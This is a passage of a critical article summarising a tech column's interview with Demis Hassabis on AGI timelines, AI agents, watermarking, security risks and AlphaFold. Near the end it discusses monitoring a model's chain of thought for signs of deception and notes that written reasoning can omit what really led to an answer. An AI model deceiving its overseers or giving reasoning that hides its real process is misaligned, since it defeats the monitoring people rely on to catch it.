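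Hassabis expected AGI in 2030, "plus or minus a year." McCracken didn't give a date, but he noted that experts disagreed wildly and that Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, thought AGI was decades away. McCracken argued that AI had already reached a critical stage just by becoming part of everyday life, because Google's products would bring both its benefits and its dangers to billions of people.

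He was most specific about agents, which he wrote had moved beyond research labs over the past year or so but still weren't entirely mainstream. The best known, OpenClaw, required technical skill and a willingness to let things go wrong, and many enthusiasts bought a separate Mac Mini to run it. Google's new agent, Gemini Spark, ran on Google's computers and connected only to apps the user approved. For the time being, it worked only with other Google services.

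Hassabis went further, calling OpenClaw "just very insecure" and saying he hadn't used it for anything real because it "might leak everything." He may well have been right, but he was launching a competitor. McCracken reported no test of Spark, which was only beginning to reach subscribers to a $100-a-month plan, and based his own comparison largely on how Google had designed it. Hassabis guessed that adapting it for ordinary people would take the rest of the year.

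McCracken also wrote that people could easily use AI to make pictures and video that looked real and, "perhaps worse," might start to suspect that genuine pictures were fakes. Google had two remedies. SynthID, which it introduced in 2023, puts a hidden mark in what its AI tools produce. By the time McCracken was writing, Google had marked 100 billion images and the equivalent of 60 years of video. Content Credentials, an industry standard that Google supports, records whether a picture came from a camera or an AI and how it has been altered since. Google was building checks for both into Search and its Gemini app, and OpenAI had agreed to support SynthID.

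Hassabis was pleased that the industry was agreeing on watermarks, and imagined browsers that would one day check everything automatically. But a watermark can only identify fakes from companies that add one, so a picture without it may be a photograph or come from another AI tool. The record from the camera is more useful for the problem McCracken thought might be worse, provided the camera makes one and it survives when people copy the picture.

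Hassabis gave the most serious warnings in the column. McCracken asked whether Google was facing the same problem as Anthropic, which had held back its Claude Mythos model because it could find and exploit weaknesses in software. "Definitely," said Hassabis, who added that Google was well placed to help developers protect their programs. He also predicted that within a year or eighteen months AI could accelerate chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. He wanted the leading labs to work on monitoring systems, including ones that follow a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering.

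McCracken said that a model's written reasoning lets researchers examine its thought process for signs of deception. That slightly overstates the case, because the written reasoning can leave out what actually led to the answer.

Hassabis was equally keen to talk about science. He also runs Isomorphic Labs, which had just raised $2.1 billion and looks for new drugs using AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. He and his colleague John Jumper had won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold. He said DeepMind never had enough computing power for all its ideas, but he thought it had done well at protecting research with no immediate product.

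He acknowledged that this was happening amid "the most voracious competition in tech history," and said of competing while being careful, "I think we get that balance right better than anyone else." McCracken printed the claim without comment and quoted nobody outside Google who might have disputed it.
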